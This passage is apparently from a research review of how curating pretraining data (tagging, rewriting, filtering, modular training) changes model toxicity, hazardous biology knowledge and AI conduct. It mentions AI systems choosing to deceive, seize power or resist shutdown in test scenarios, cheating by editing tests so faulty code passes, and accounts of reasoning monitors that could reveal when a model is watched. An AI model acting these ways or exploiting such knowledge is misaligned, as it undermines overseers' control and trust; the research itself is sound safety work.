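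Korbak and colleagues also trained models without the markers on half or 90% of the data, then introduced the markers. Neither version became as harmless as the model trained with markers throughout, even though the shorter of these late stages used 300 million tokens, a far larger share of training than fine-tuning usually takes. But the models were very small, and the late stage used the same family of methods as pretraining. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because its results were not competitive, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current post-training would perform.

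When the aim was Python code that follows a style guide, filtering produced fewer violations than markers did. Markers also gave only incomplete protection against hostile prompts. Over ten rounds in which another language model wrote increasingly effective prompts, the tagged model's toxicity kept rising with no clear limit, although it stayed well below the ordinary model's.

### Rewriting harmful text with context

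In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the harmful text itself. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score. A language model then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 into formats such as classroom lectures and podcasts, adding an explanation of the dangers. In one example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

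The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards every model complied with almost no harmful requests, so the different treatments of the pretraining data would have seemed equally good at that point. Large differences appeared when the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety.

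| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with, after mathematics | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals too | 25.1% | |
| With moral lessons too | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing every page that scored above 0 made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model never exposed to harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues connect this finding to their own result that stories of misbehaving AI improved a model's conduct after post-training. But the five-point rise is the smallest change in the table, and the filter was strict enough to discard some harmless pages too.

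In the same table, the value of the harmful pages depends on the alternative. Keeping them unchanged lowered the compliance rate by 5 points compared with leaving them out, but raised it by about 5 points compared with rewriting the milder ones and dropping the rest. A developer should therefore count an original page as useful if the only other option is to delete it, but as harmful if the page can be rewritten.

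It is less clear how much the original pages contributed to the rewritten text. The language model that rewrote them had already had safety training, and its explanations would carry some of that training into the new corpus. Maini and colleagues did not compare their rewritten pages with the same amount of ethical discussion generated from harmless pages, so the gain could come mostly from the added commentary.

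Average benchmark accuracy hardly changed, but individual scores changed more. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.2% with unfiltered text to 33.3% with all the new material. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, while accuracy on MMLU rose slightly.

The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text. During generation, they repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. Combined with the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, this lowered compliance after the mathematics training to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, compliance was about 30%, consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that markers introduced late work less well.

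Maini and colleagues also propose that anyone who releases a pretraining corpus should publish a data safety report card. The card shows how a sample of the text is distributed over the six safety scores, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. This would help developers compare corpora, but it doesn't measure the text's effect on a model. A corpus containing only pages with a score of 0 would have the best possible distribution of scores, yet it produced the least safe model in the table.

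### Rewriting only the toxic words

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to keep more of the original text. They use a language model to rewrite each toxic passage and a smaller model, trained on hate speech, to identify words to avoid. When the smaller model gives a word a much higher probability than the main model does, the method makes that word less likely. It produces several versions of each passage and selects the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

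The researchers applied this to a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. For GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rate fell from 54% to 18%, and for LLaMA2-7B from 59% to 16%. MMLU accuracy fell by one point for GPT2-XL and about two for LLaMA2-7B. Writing quality declined more. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and its output became much more repetitive.

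Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they did not pretrain a model on the rewritten text. They also did not fine-tune on the same amount of ordinary polite text, so the rewritten passages may have helped only because they were inoffensive. The experiment described earlier did pretrain small models on rewritten toxic sentences, but the rewriting did little to reduce social bias.

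The two kinds of rewriting also preserve different things. Maini and colleagues keep the subject of a harmful page and add a judgement about it, so a model can still learn what a lynching was and why it was wrong. Shao and colleagues remove the hostility but keep as much of the meaning as they can, and they acknowledge that this can also remove sarcasm and emotional force. They did not test whether their models could still recognise an insult.

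### When the model sees the safety text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rewritten pages and refusals but varies when they first appear. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten pages and refusals. With ordinary text generation, the base models that received these additions from the 20% or 60% mark were the safest. The base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request.

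That last result supports rewriting over filtering, but it doesn't show whether the original harmful pages have value, because none of the four models was trained on them untreated. Introducing the new material earlier did not reduce average benchmark accuracy, which was 37.2% for the model trained on it from the start and 36.1% for the model never trained on it.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the end of pretraining. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy received safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Another received ordinary web pages. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed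 by the same DPO with preference data from UltraFeedback, which Li and colleagues had also used.

After supervised fine-tuning, the safety copy refused harmful requests no more often than the web copy. DPO, which rewarded helpfulness, then removed much of the refusal behavior in both. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, with drops of 17 and 6 points. A developer who tested the models only after supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that the safety text had no value.

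The order of the text also mattered. The average loss under DPO was about 21 points when the safety text came after a block of filtered web pages, and about 36 when it came before. Documents about how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, although they contained more explicit refusal language. This fits the idea that a model benefits from seeing harmful material along with a reason to reject it. However, the six options did not include raw toxic text, so the experiment cannot show whether the critiques were necessary.

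The safety copy was better protected, but it also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on benchmarks. A classifier's harmfulness ratings of the answers showed at most a weak difference between the two copies, so the safety text mainly preserved a general tendency to refuse.

The effect also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of training. The safety copy's advantage was 9 points when the model had trained on 49 billion tokens, 3 points at 504 billion and about half a point at 4 trillion. If the effect depends on the share of training, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need at least 4 billion tokens of such text. A normal midtraining stage could easily include that much, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

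These follow-up experiments use more realistic post-training than steering, but they do not repeat Li and colleagues' comparison of raw toxic text with clean text on a larger model. The closest evidence against generalising from that comparison concerns medical content rather than toxic text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that refusal training on medical questions generalised better in these models than in unfiltered ones. A model may be able to recognise a subject like medicine from a few words without knowing much about it, but may need many more examples to recognise toxicity, which is a way of speaking that can occur in any subject.

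## Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of biological or chemical weapons can define the alignment utility as the model's failure on a test of related knowledge. The facts in such a test come from a small part of the corpus, mostly scientific papers, whereas toxic language can appear on almost any kind of page. A recipe or a football report teaches a model no virology, so adding or removing it does not change this utility, however much it contributes to general skill.

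### A conflict confined to a few documents

Rank correlation is not very informative when most documents have a value of zero. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 50 teach hazardous facts to the same degree and 950 teach none. The ignorance ranking can only separate the 50 from the 950, so it orders 47,500 of the 499,500 pairs. If ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement, Kendall's correlation with any capability ranking must lie between −0.095 and 0.095. It is −0.095 when the 50 hazardous documents are the most useful ones for skill, which is a severe conflict, and 0.095 when they are the least useful, which is no conflict. Both values are close to zero, as they would be for two unrelated rankings.

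How much skill the hazardous documents provide depends mainly on dual-use science, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications. Research on how viruses spread helps people design vaccines, and some of it could also help someone who wants to cause harm. A filter that removes only the most sensitive papers may leave enough background for a model to work out much of what is missing, but removing the background as well makes the model worse at ordinary biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity as another unresolved case, because attackers and defenders need closely related skills.

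### Filtering biology out of 400 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues measured what a developer gives up by filtering out this kind of biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion tokens came from a midtraining mix rich in scientific papers.

The filter began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on sensitive topics. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small classifier judged the remaining 8%. Matching words takes almost no computing power and the classifier read few documents, so building and running the whole filter added only 0.83% to the compute for training.

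The researchers also tried removing every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier. This removed 9.4% of documents in the midtraining data, compared with 5.0% when the final decision depended on the classifier. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, repeating a little text where necessary.

Both hazard columns in the table use questions from WMDP-Bio, on which guessing would score 25% and a lower score is better. The last column averages MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of common sense.

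| Filter | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored close to chance only when the researchers left out the list of options and compared the probability the models gave to each answer separately. With the options listed, they still scored about 35%, partly through guesswork. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original exam, and three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without being shown the question. O'Brien and colleagues excluded those 405 from the multiple-choice results, but subtler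 clues may remain. The filtered models may also have learned enough general biology to rule out some wrong answers, so the 35% does not show that they were completely ignorant.

General skill hardly changed. The average rose for the model with a classifier in midtraining, but nearly all of the rise comes from LAMBADA, a test of finishing story passages, where accuracy went from 47% to 54%. A biology filter is unlikely to improve that skill, so the gain probably reflects chance or the text that replaced the removed documents. With the blocklist alone, the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological, including virology.

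The filter removed many documents that had nothing to do with dangerous biology. A random sample included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. Such pages would probably have neither raised nor lowered the models' scores on the hazard test, and a more precise filter could have kept them. The models still lost very little skill, which suggests that the discarded text was easy to replace.

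The hazard scores may overstate how much the filter achieved. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist and trained the classifier with papers from the same collection that the exam's writers had used for their questions. A filter built this way should be especially good at removing the knowledge that exam tests, and may leave more knowledge of sensitive topics the exam doesn't cover. The models were also weak by current standards, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the original exam.

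The effect of filtering was fairly durable. Extensive fine-tuning on relevant papers raised the filtered models' scores, but they stayed below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. However, when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

Actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining may make it harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus without medical text and regularly interrupted training to suppress any medical knowledge that had formed. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model trained only on filtered data.

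O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about sensitive biology, hoping that models would learn errors instead of accurate knowledge. This had no clear advantage over filtering. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their hazard scores, perhaps because text in the style of biology helped them guess what a right answer looks like. If a document's value is defined by its effect on exam scores, even one full of mistakes can therefore count as hazardous.

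These results look inconsistent with the finding by Maini and colleagues that a model trained only on the safest pages became less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and propensity differently. A model needs no specific knowledge to be insulting or to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples of such behaviour may only leave it unprepared. Specific scientific facts come from a small set of documents, and a model that never saw those documents has few other ways to learn them. This explanation fits the experiments, but nobody has tested it by applying both kinds of filter to the same corpus.

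### Anthropic's 33% reduction

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on unfiltered data. They drew on a larger pool of text so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

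On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The headline result is a reduction of 33%, because the researchers counted only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

Subtracting the chance level makes sense, since a model can score 25% by guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so a loss of 2.9 points counts as a 33% reduction. Had it scored 80%, the same loss would have been a reduction of about 5%. The small denominator also magnifies the uncertainty. If the margins are standard errors, the 33% is uncertain by roughly 6 percentage points in either direction.

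By the same formula, the reduction for O'Brien and colleagues' model with the classifier in midtraining was 50% on the multiple-choice questions and 84% when the answers were rated separately. The format of the test can therefore matter as much as the choice of filter. These results don't show which filter was better, because the models and questions were different.

At the same threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant decline in predicting prose or code, on MMLU as a whole, or on its chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear effect. As they made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, where one would expect dual-use text to matter most.

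Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier best at recognising hazardous text did not make the best filter. On artificial test documents, a large language model with written instructions slightly outperformed the small fine-tuned classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94. But adding the large model as a second step in the filter eliminated the benefit, and the trained model's hazard score rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Whatever the cause, a classifier's accuracy at labelling text does not reliably predict how removing that text will change a model.

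### Labelling tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects by filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine to represent the knowledge to remove and biology to represent the knowledge to keep. This is a hard test because the two subjects share much of their vocabulary.

In a corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least some medical tokens. A document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical sentences in the remaining pages.

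Labelling billions of tokens by hand is impractical, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases instead of isolated keywords. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

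Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using the labels. In masking, a medical token stays in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it. They trained models with 521 million parameters at many filter settings. For any given loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering. Some of the apparent conflict between forgetting medicine and learning biology therefore came from the size of the unit being filtered, as Coalson and colleagues had found for toxicity.

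To express the effect in terms of compute, the researchers recorded the loss that a filtered model reached on medical text. They then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model would need

If a filtered model trained with 100 units of compute predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 2 units, the slowdown is 50. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

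The second figure is probably less exact than it sounds. The main series of models ran from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with training data in proportion to size, which implies that compute varied by a factor of roughly 900. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the compute would be smaller than any in that series, so the estimate seems to depend on extrapolating from a fitted line. Prediction loss also favours token filtering, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because filtering directly prevents the model from being trained on the predictions that the test scores.

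They therefore also gave the largest models ordinary exams. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. After chat training, the token-filtered models answered far fewer health questions correctly than the unfiltered model, and their answers were much less relevant and coherent. One of them blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying and social media. That answer is a success if the objective is ignorance, but it could harm someone who wanted advice. A developer who makes a model ignorant of a subject also has to teach the model to decline questions about that subject.

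The improvement in refusal training mentioned earlier depended on the kind of filtering. The researchers taught the chat models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, with these results:

- After token removal, the model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- After token masking, it refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
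- After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think that token removal makes refusal easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In another test, small models with token filtering were poor at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer would find it difficult to make such a model answer questions on one of these subjects and refuse questions on the other.

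Both kinds of filtering caused a greater slowdown in larger models. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so a growing slowdown doesn't guarantee that a very large filtered model will lack medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a good deal from the few passages that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models will need more extensive filtering for this reason.

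Filtering was about ten times less effective when smaller models trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run. A developer who waits until midtraining to filter cannot expect the same result as one who filters from the start.

All of these filters select text by subject, which is only a proxy for its value. A passage can improve a model's medical ability without containing a medical term, and many medical passages may not improve it at all. Rathi and Radford suggest using influence functions to find the text that actually improves the unwanted ability. Nobody seems to have tried this for hazardous knowledge at pretraining scale.

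### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei agreed that filtering's main advantage is that nobody can extract information that a model never learned. But removing only the information directly related to these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei expected that effective filtering would require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify the loss to scientific users.

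Wei also objected that models increasingly use tools to look things up, and a model that can search for and read a paper depends less on having seen it in training. Anthropic instead favours classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs, which it can update when someone finds a way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering out material on subjects with few beneficial uses.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, replied that this was too little evidence to settle the matter. Wei had given no figures for the loss of dangerous ability or of related knowledge, and had not said how sophisticated the filters were. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had tested the models with exam questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts. This matters because a model could fail a written exam and still be useful in a laboratory, or the reverse.

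O'Brien's most specific point was that, in the earlier experiments, replacing the removed data with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless biological knowledge. If Anthropic had used ordinary web pages instead, its models might have lost more of that knowledge than necessary.

The two also had different threats in mind. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers, where it can monitor every conversation and block suspicious ones. Filtering adds less protection there, particularly if the model can search the web and needs monitoring anyway. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot monitor its users, who can remove refusal training with little effort. The model's lack of hazardous knowledge is one of the few protections that remain after publication. O'Brien also noted that only a small group of scientists may need the dual-use knowledge, in which case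 a developer could give them a separate model.

Wei's argument is stronger for the most capable hosted models, and O'Brien's is stronger for open ones. The published experiments are not enough to show who is right about the central question of how much biology a developer would have to remove. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a small model can lose most of its measurable hazardous knowledge and keep its general scores. But a much larger model could combine scattered facts from the remaining biology in ways a small one cannot, and the only report from a developer of such models includes no data.

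Developers of genome and protein models have mostly chosen filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Such data is easier to filter than ordinary text because biological databases record which organism a sequence comes from. But without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows how much the exclusion changed its abilities.

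### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Another approach is to train on the dual-use text but control access to what the model learns from it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that learns to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker and to refuse without it. The company's software inserts the marker, and a user who types it into a prompt still gets a refusal. The knowledge remains in the model, so the method fails if someone gets around the marker. It would offer little protection in a model with published weights, because users would control the software.

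Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead try to confine the knowledge to parameters that a developer can delete. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to each layer for every dual-use subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the general parameters did so only about half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mostly in the module. A developer can keep the module to preserve the model's skill in virology, or delete it, which should leave a model resembling one that never trained on the subject.

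Roland and colleagues scored the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. They began with a model trained on children's stories and treated four story topics as removable. On the topics they kept, GRAM averaged 0.95 and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM had a ratio of 0.61 and the filtered models had 0.65. The reductions are modest, probably because stories on different topics share most of their language.

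They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module reduced the corresponding ability about as much as filtering had, with little effect on general text. The reduction also withstood a limited amount of later fine-tuning about as well. Five filtered models would have required five training runs, whereas GRAM needed one. A developer can switch its four modules on or off independently, so that single run gives sixteen possible combinations.

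With ordinary filtering, a developer who includes a virology paper to make the model more skilled also gives it any hazardous knowledge the paper contains. With GRAM, the paper can improve the version of the model that has the virology module while having much less effect on the version without it. If the separation were perfect, the only reason to exclude the paper for its hazardous knowledge would be the risk that someone might obtain the full model.

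GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When the researchers removed the labels from a random half of the data, the filtered models trained on unlabelled dual-use text as if it were ordinary. In GRAM, all the modules stayed active for unlabelled text, and the relevant one still absorbed much of it. A real classifier, however, would tend to miss particular kinds of documents, such as those in unusual formats or other languages. Roland and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

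The method's results were close to those of filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without the virology module widened with size. Like Rathi and Radford's slowdown, this widening is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

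The evidence for GRAM so far comes from measuring how well models predict text, not how well they perform tasks, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any product and may never do so. It also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For example, a module can hold facts that appear mainly in virology papers, but a model that reasons well about ordinary cell biology might reconstruct some of them after the module is removed.

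## Text about AI systems and the model's own conduct

Pretraining corpora contain text about AI, including science fiction, news reports and research on AI safety. A story about a scheming computer may give a model an idea of how AI systems behave, whereas a virology paper gives it facts. Because the model is itself an AI system, that idea could affect its own conduct. The alignment utility here is how often a model picks the better action in scenarios that give it an incentive to deceive people, gain power or resist shutdown.

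### How descriptions could become behaviour

To predict text well, a base model has to learn what different kinds of characters tend to do. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model continues in whatever way its training data makes likely for an AI assistant. If the AI systems in that data mostly lie and seize control, the model becomes more likely to do the same. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

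The hypothesis requires a model to apply what it learned from descriptions when those descriptions are absent from the prompt. Suppose a corpus contains many articles about a chatbot that always answers in German. A model trained on them might answer in German when a prompt assigns it that chatbot's name, even if the corpus contains none of the chatbot's conversations.

*Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, an online survey of the idea, lists two kinds of early proposal. In 2023 Beren Millidge argued for removing research on alignment and machine learning from training data. Others suggested adding fiction about AI systems that act as good role models.

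According to an older argument in AI safety, a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown because both help it reach the goal, whatever stories it was trained on. This explanation is compatible with the one based on stories, but the two have different implications for how much data curation can achieve. If the incentive matters most, better stories might change how a model answers a written question but leave a capable agent's behaviour much the same.

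### Four versions of one corpus

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left the first model's data unfiltered and removed text about AI from the second's. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the unfiltered text, making up about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The system behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

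The filter was deliberately broad. It removed any page containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model", and any page that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. The filter therefore removed neutral and technical writing about AI as well as stories of machines turning on people.

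Language models wrote the synthetic documents, which included research papers, news articles and film plots. The documents were based on 2,671 of the test questions, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text.

The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time on the matching questions and 40% of the time on the held-out questions. The corresponding rates were 31% and 22% for the filtered model, 51% and 40% with bad examples, and 9% and 6% with good ones.

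Each question has two options, so a model that guessed would choose badly half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% could reflect confusion as much as a bad disposition. Its answers also depended more than the other models' on which option came first. This makes the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models hard to interpret. The 9% is much easier to interpret, because a model cannot get that far below 50% by guessing.

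The good examples may have worked so well because they resembled the test. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction in midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the documents based on test questions, even though the rewritten novels came to about 880 million tokens. They suggest that this is because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, or because the documents worked mainly through their similarity to the questions. Text that resembles the test often raises scores on capability benchmarks too. The held-out questions only partly address this concern, because the same language model wrote them in the same format, about the same kinds of risk.

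### When the examples appear

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. They also trained models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The assistants were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

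| Training text | Base model, matching | Base model, held-out | Assistant, matching | Assistant, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
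| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Good examples improved conduct at every stage, before and after post-training. The value of the bad examples depended on when they were added. Adding them throughout training made the base model slightly worse on the matching questions but made the assistant much better than the unfiltered assistant. Adding them only late in training made both the base model and the assistant worse.

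The difference between the first two rows of bad examples is especially strange. Both models trained on the same 500 million tokens of bad examples in midtraining, but the one that had already trained on another 5 billion behaved better. Taken literally, the results mean that the 5 billion extra tokens about misbehaving AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 67% to 51% in the base model and from 42% to 21% in the assistant.

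Tice and colleagues draw on Li and colleagues' work on toxic text for the idea that early exposure helps post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because much of the improvement was present before post-training. The rate of bad choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of bad examples in the training data hadn't changed, and the researchers can't clearly explain why. They were able to do only one run of each kind, and their margins of error cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions, so the sharp fall could be peculiar to one run.

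Ordinary training can produce roughly the same low rate of bad choices on this test without these added documents. With the same instruction, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models of similar size chose badly 8% and 13% of the time on the matching questions. Their training differed in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for any particular cause.

The differences between the assistants persisted after further training on 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. In preliminary results from an earlier set of models and a shorter round of fine-tuning, some models instead moved back towards the behaviour they had before post-training.

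### What the examples cost in skill

After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven benchmarks. Removing text about AI lowered the average to 48%, adding good examples only late in training lowered it to 47%, and adding them throughout training lowered it to 45%.

The drop in scores probably has little to do with good behaviour, since bad examples throughout training also lowered the average, to 46%. In both cases, much of the loss came from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the score fell from 66% to 55% with good examples and 54% with bad ones. With good examples added throughout training on the filtered corpus, the PIQA score stayed at 66%, but the score on school mathematics problems fell to 24%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. These swings suggest that chance, or the order of the training text, accounts for part of the drop. The synthetic documents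 also replaced some web text whose creators had tuned it for some of the same benchmarks.

A capability ranking would therefore put the good and bad examples close together, slightly below ordinary web text, while a ranking by the base model's conduct would put them at opposite ends. The conflict over virology papers is different because the same facts raise both skill and hazard. A developer who chose text by benchmark score would have no reason to include the good examples, but including them would lower the score by only a few points.

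### Ignorance about AI risk

One objection to removing discussion of AI from pretraining data is that a model needs it to understand AI risk. People use models to help with safety research and may ask them for advice about regulating AI. A model that had never encountered the idea of a deceptive AI system would be poor at both.

The missing text could also matter during post-training. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for cheating, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. A model trained without text about such cheating may try it less often. But if it discovers it by chance and is rewarded, it also lacks the background to treat the reward as its developers' mistake, and it might generalise from cheating on tests to behaving badly elsewhere.

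Tice and colleagues share the first concern and don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Adding good examples to the unfiltered corpus reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. Once the good examples were present, also filtering the corpus lowered the assistant's rate of bad choices only from 9% to 7%, which they consider too small a gain to justify the effort and the loss of useful text.

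They do see a case for removing some material. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. Removing these accounts is closer to filtering hazardous knowledge, because the aim is to withhold specific facts.

Nobody has measured how much filtering reduced the model's understanding of AI risk. The seven benchmarks cover subjects such as school science, mathematics and following instructions, so they would hardly show the loss.

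### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to apply the method to a more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the good documents, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of bad documents. A third copy received neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

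This post-training included no safety training, so that it would neither hide nor amplify the effect of the documents. The three models scored about the same on science and programming tests.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than before, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose well much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

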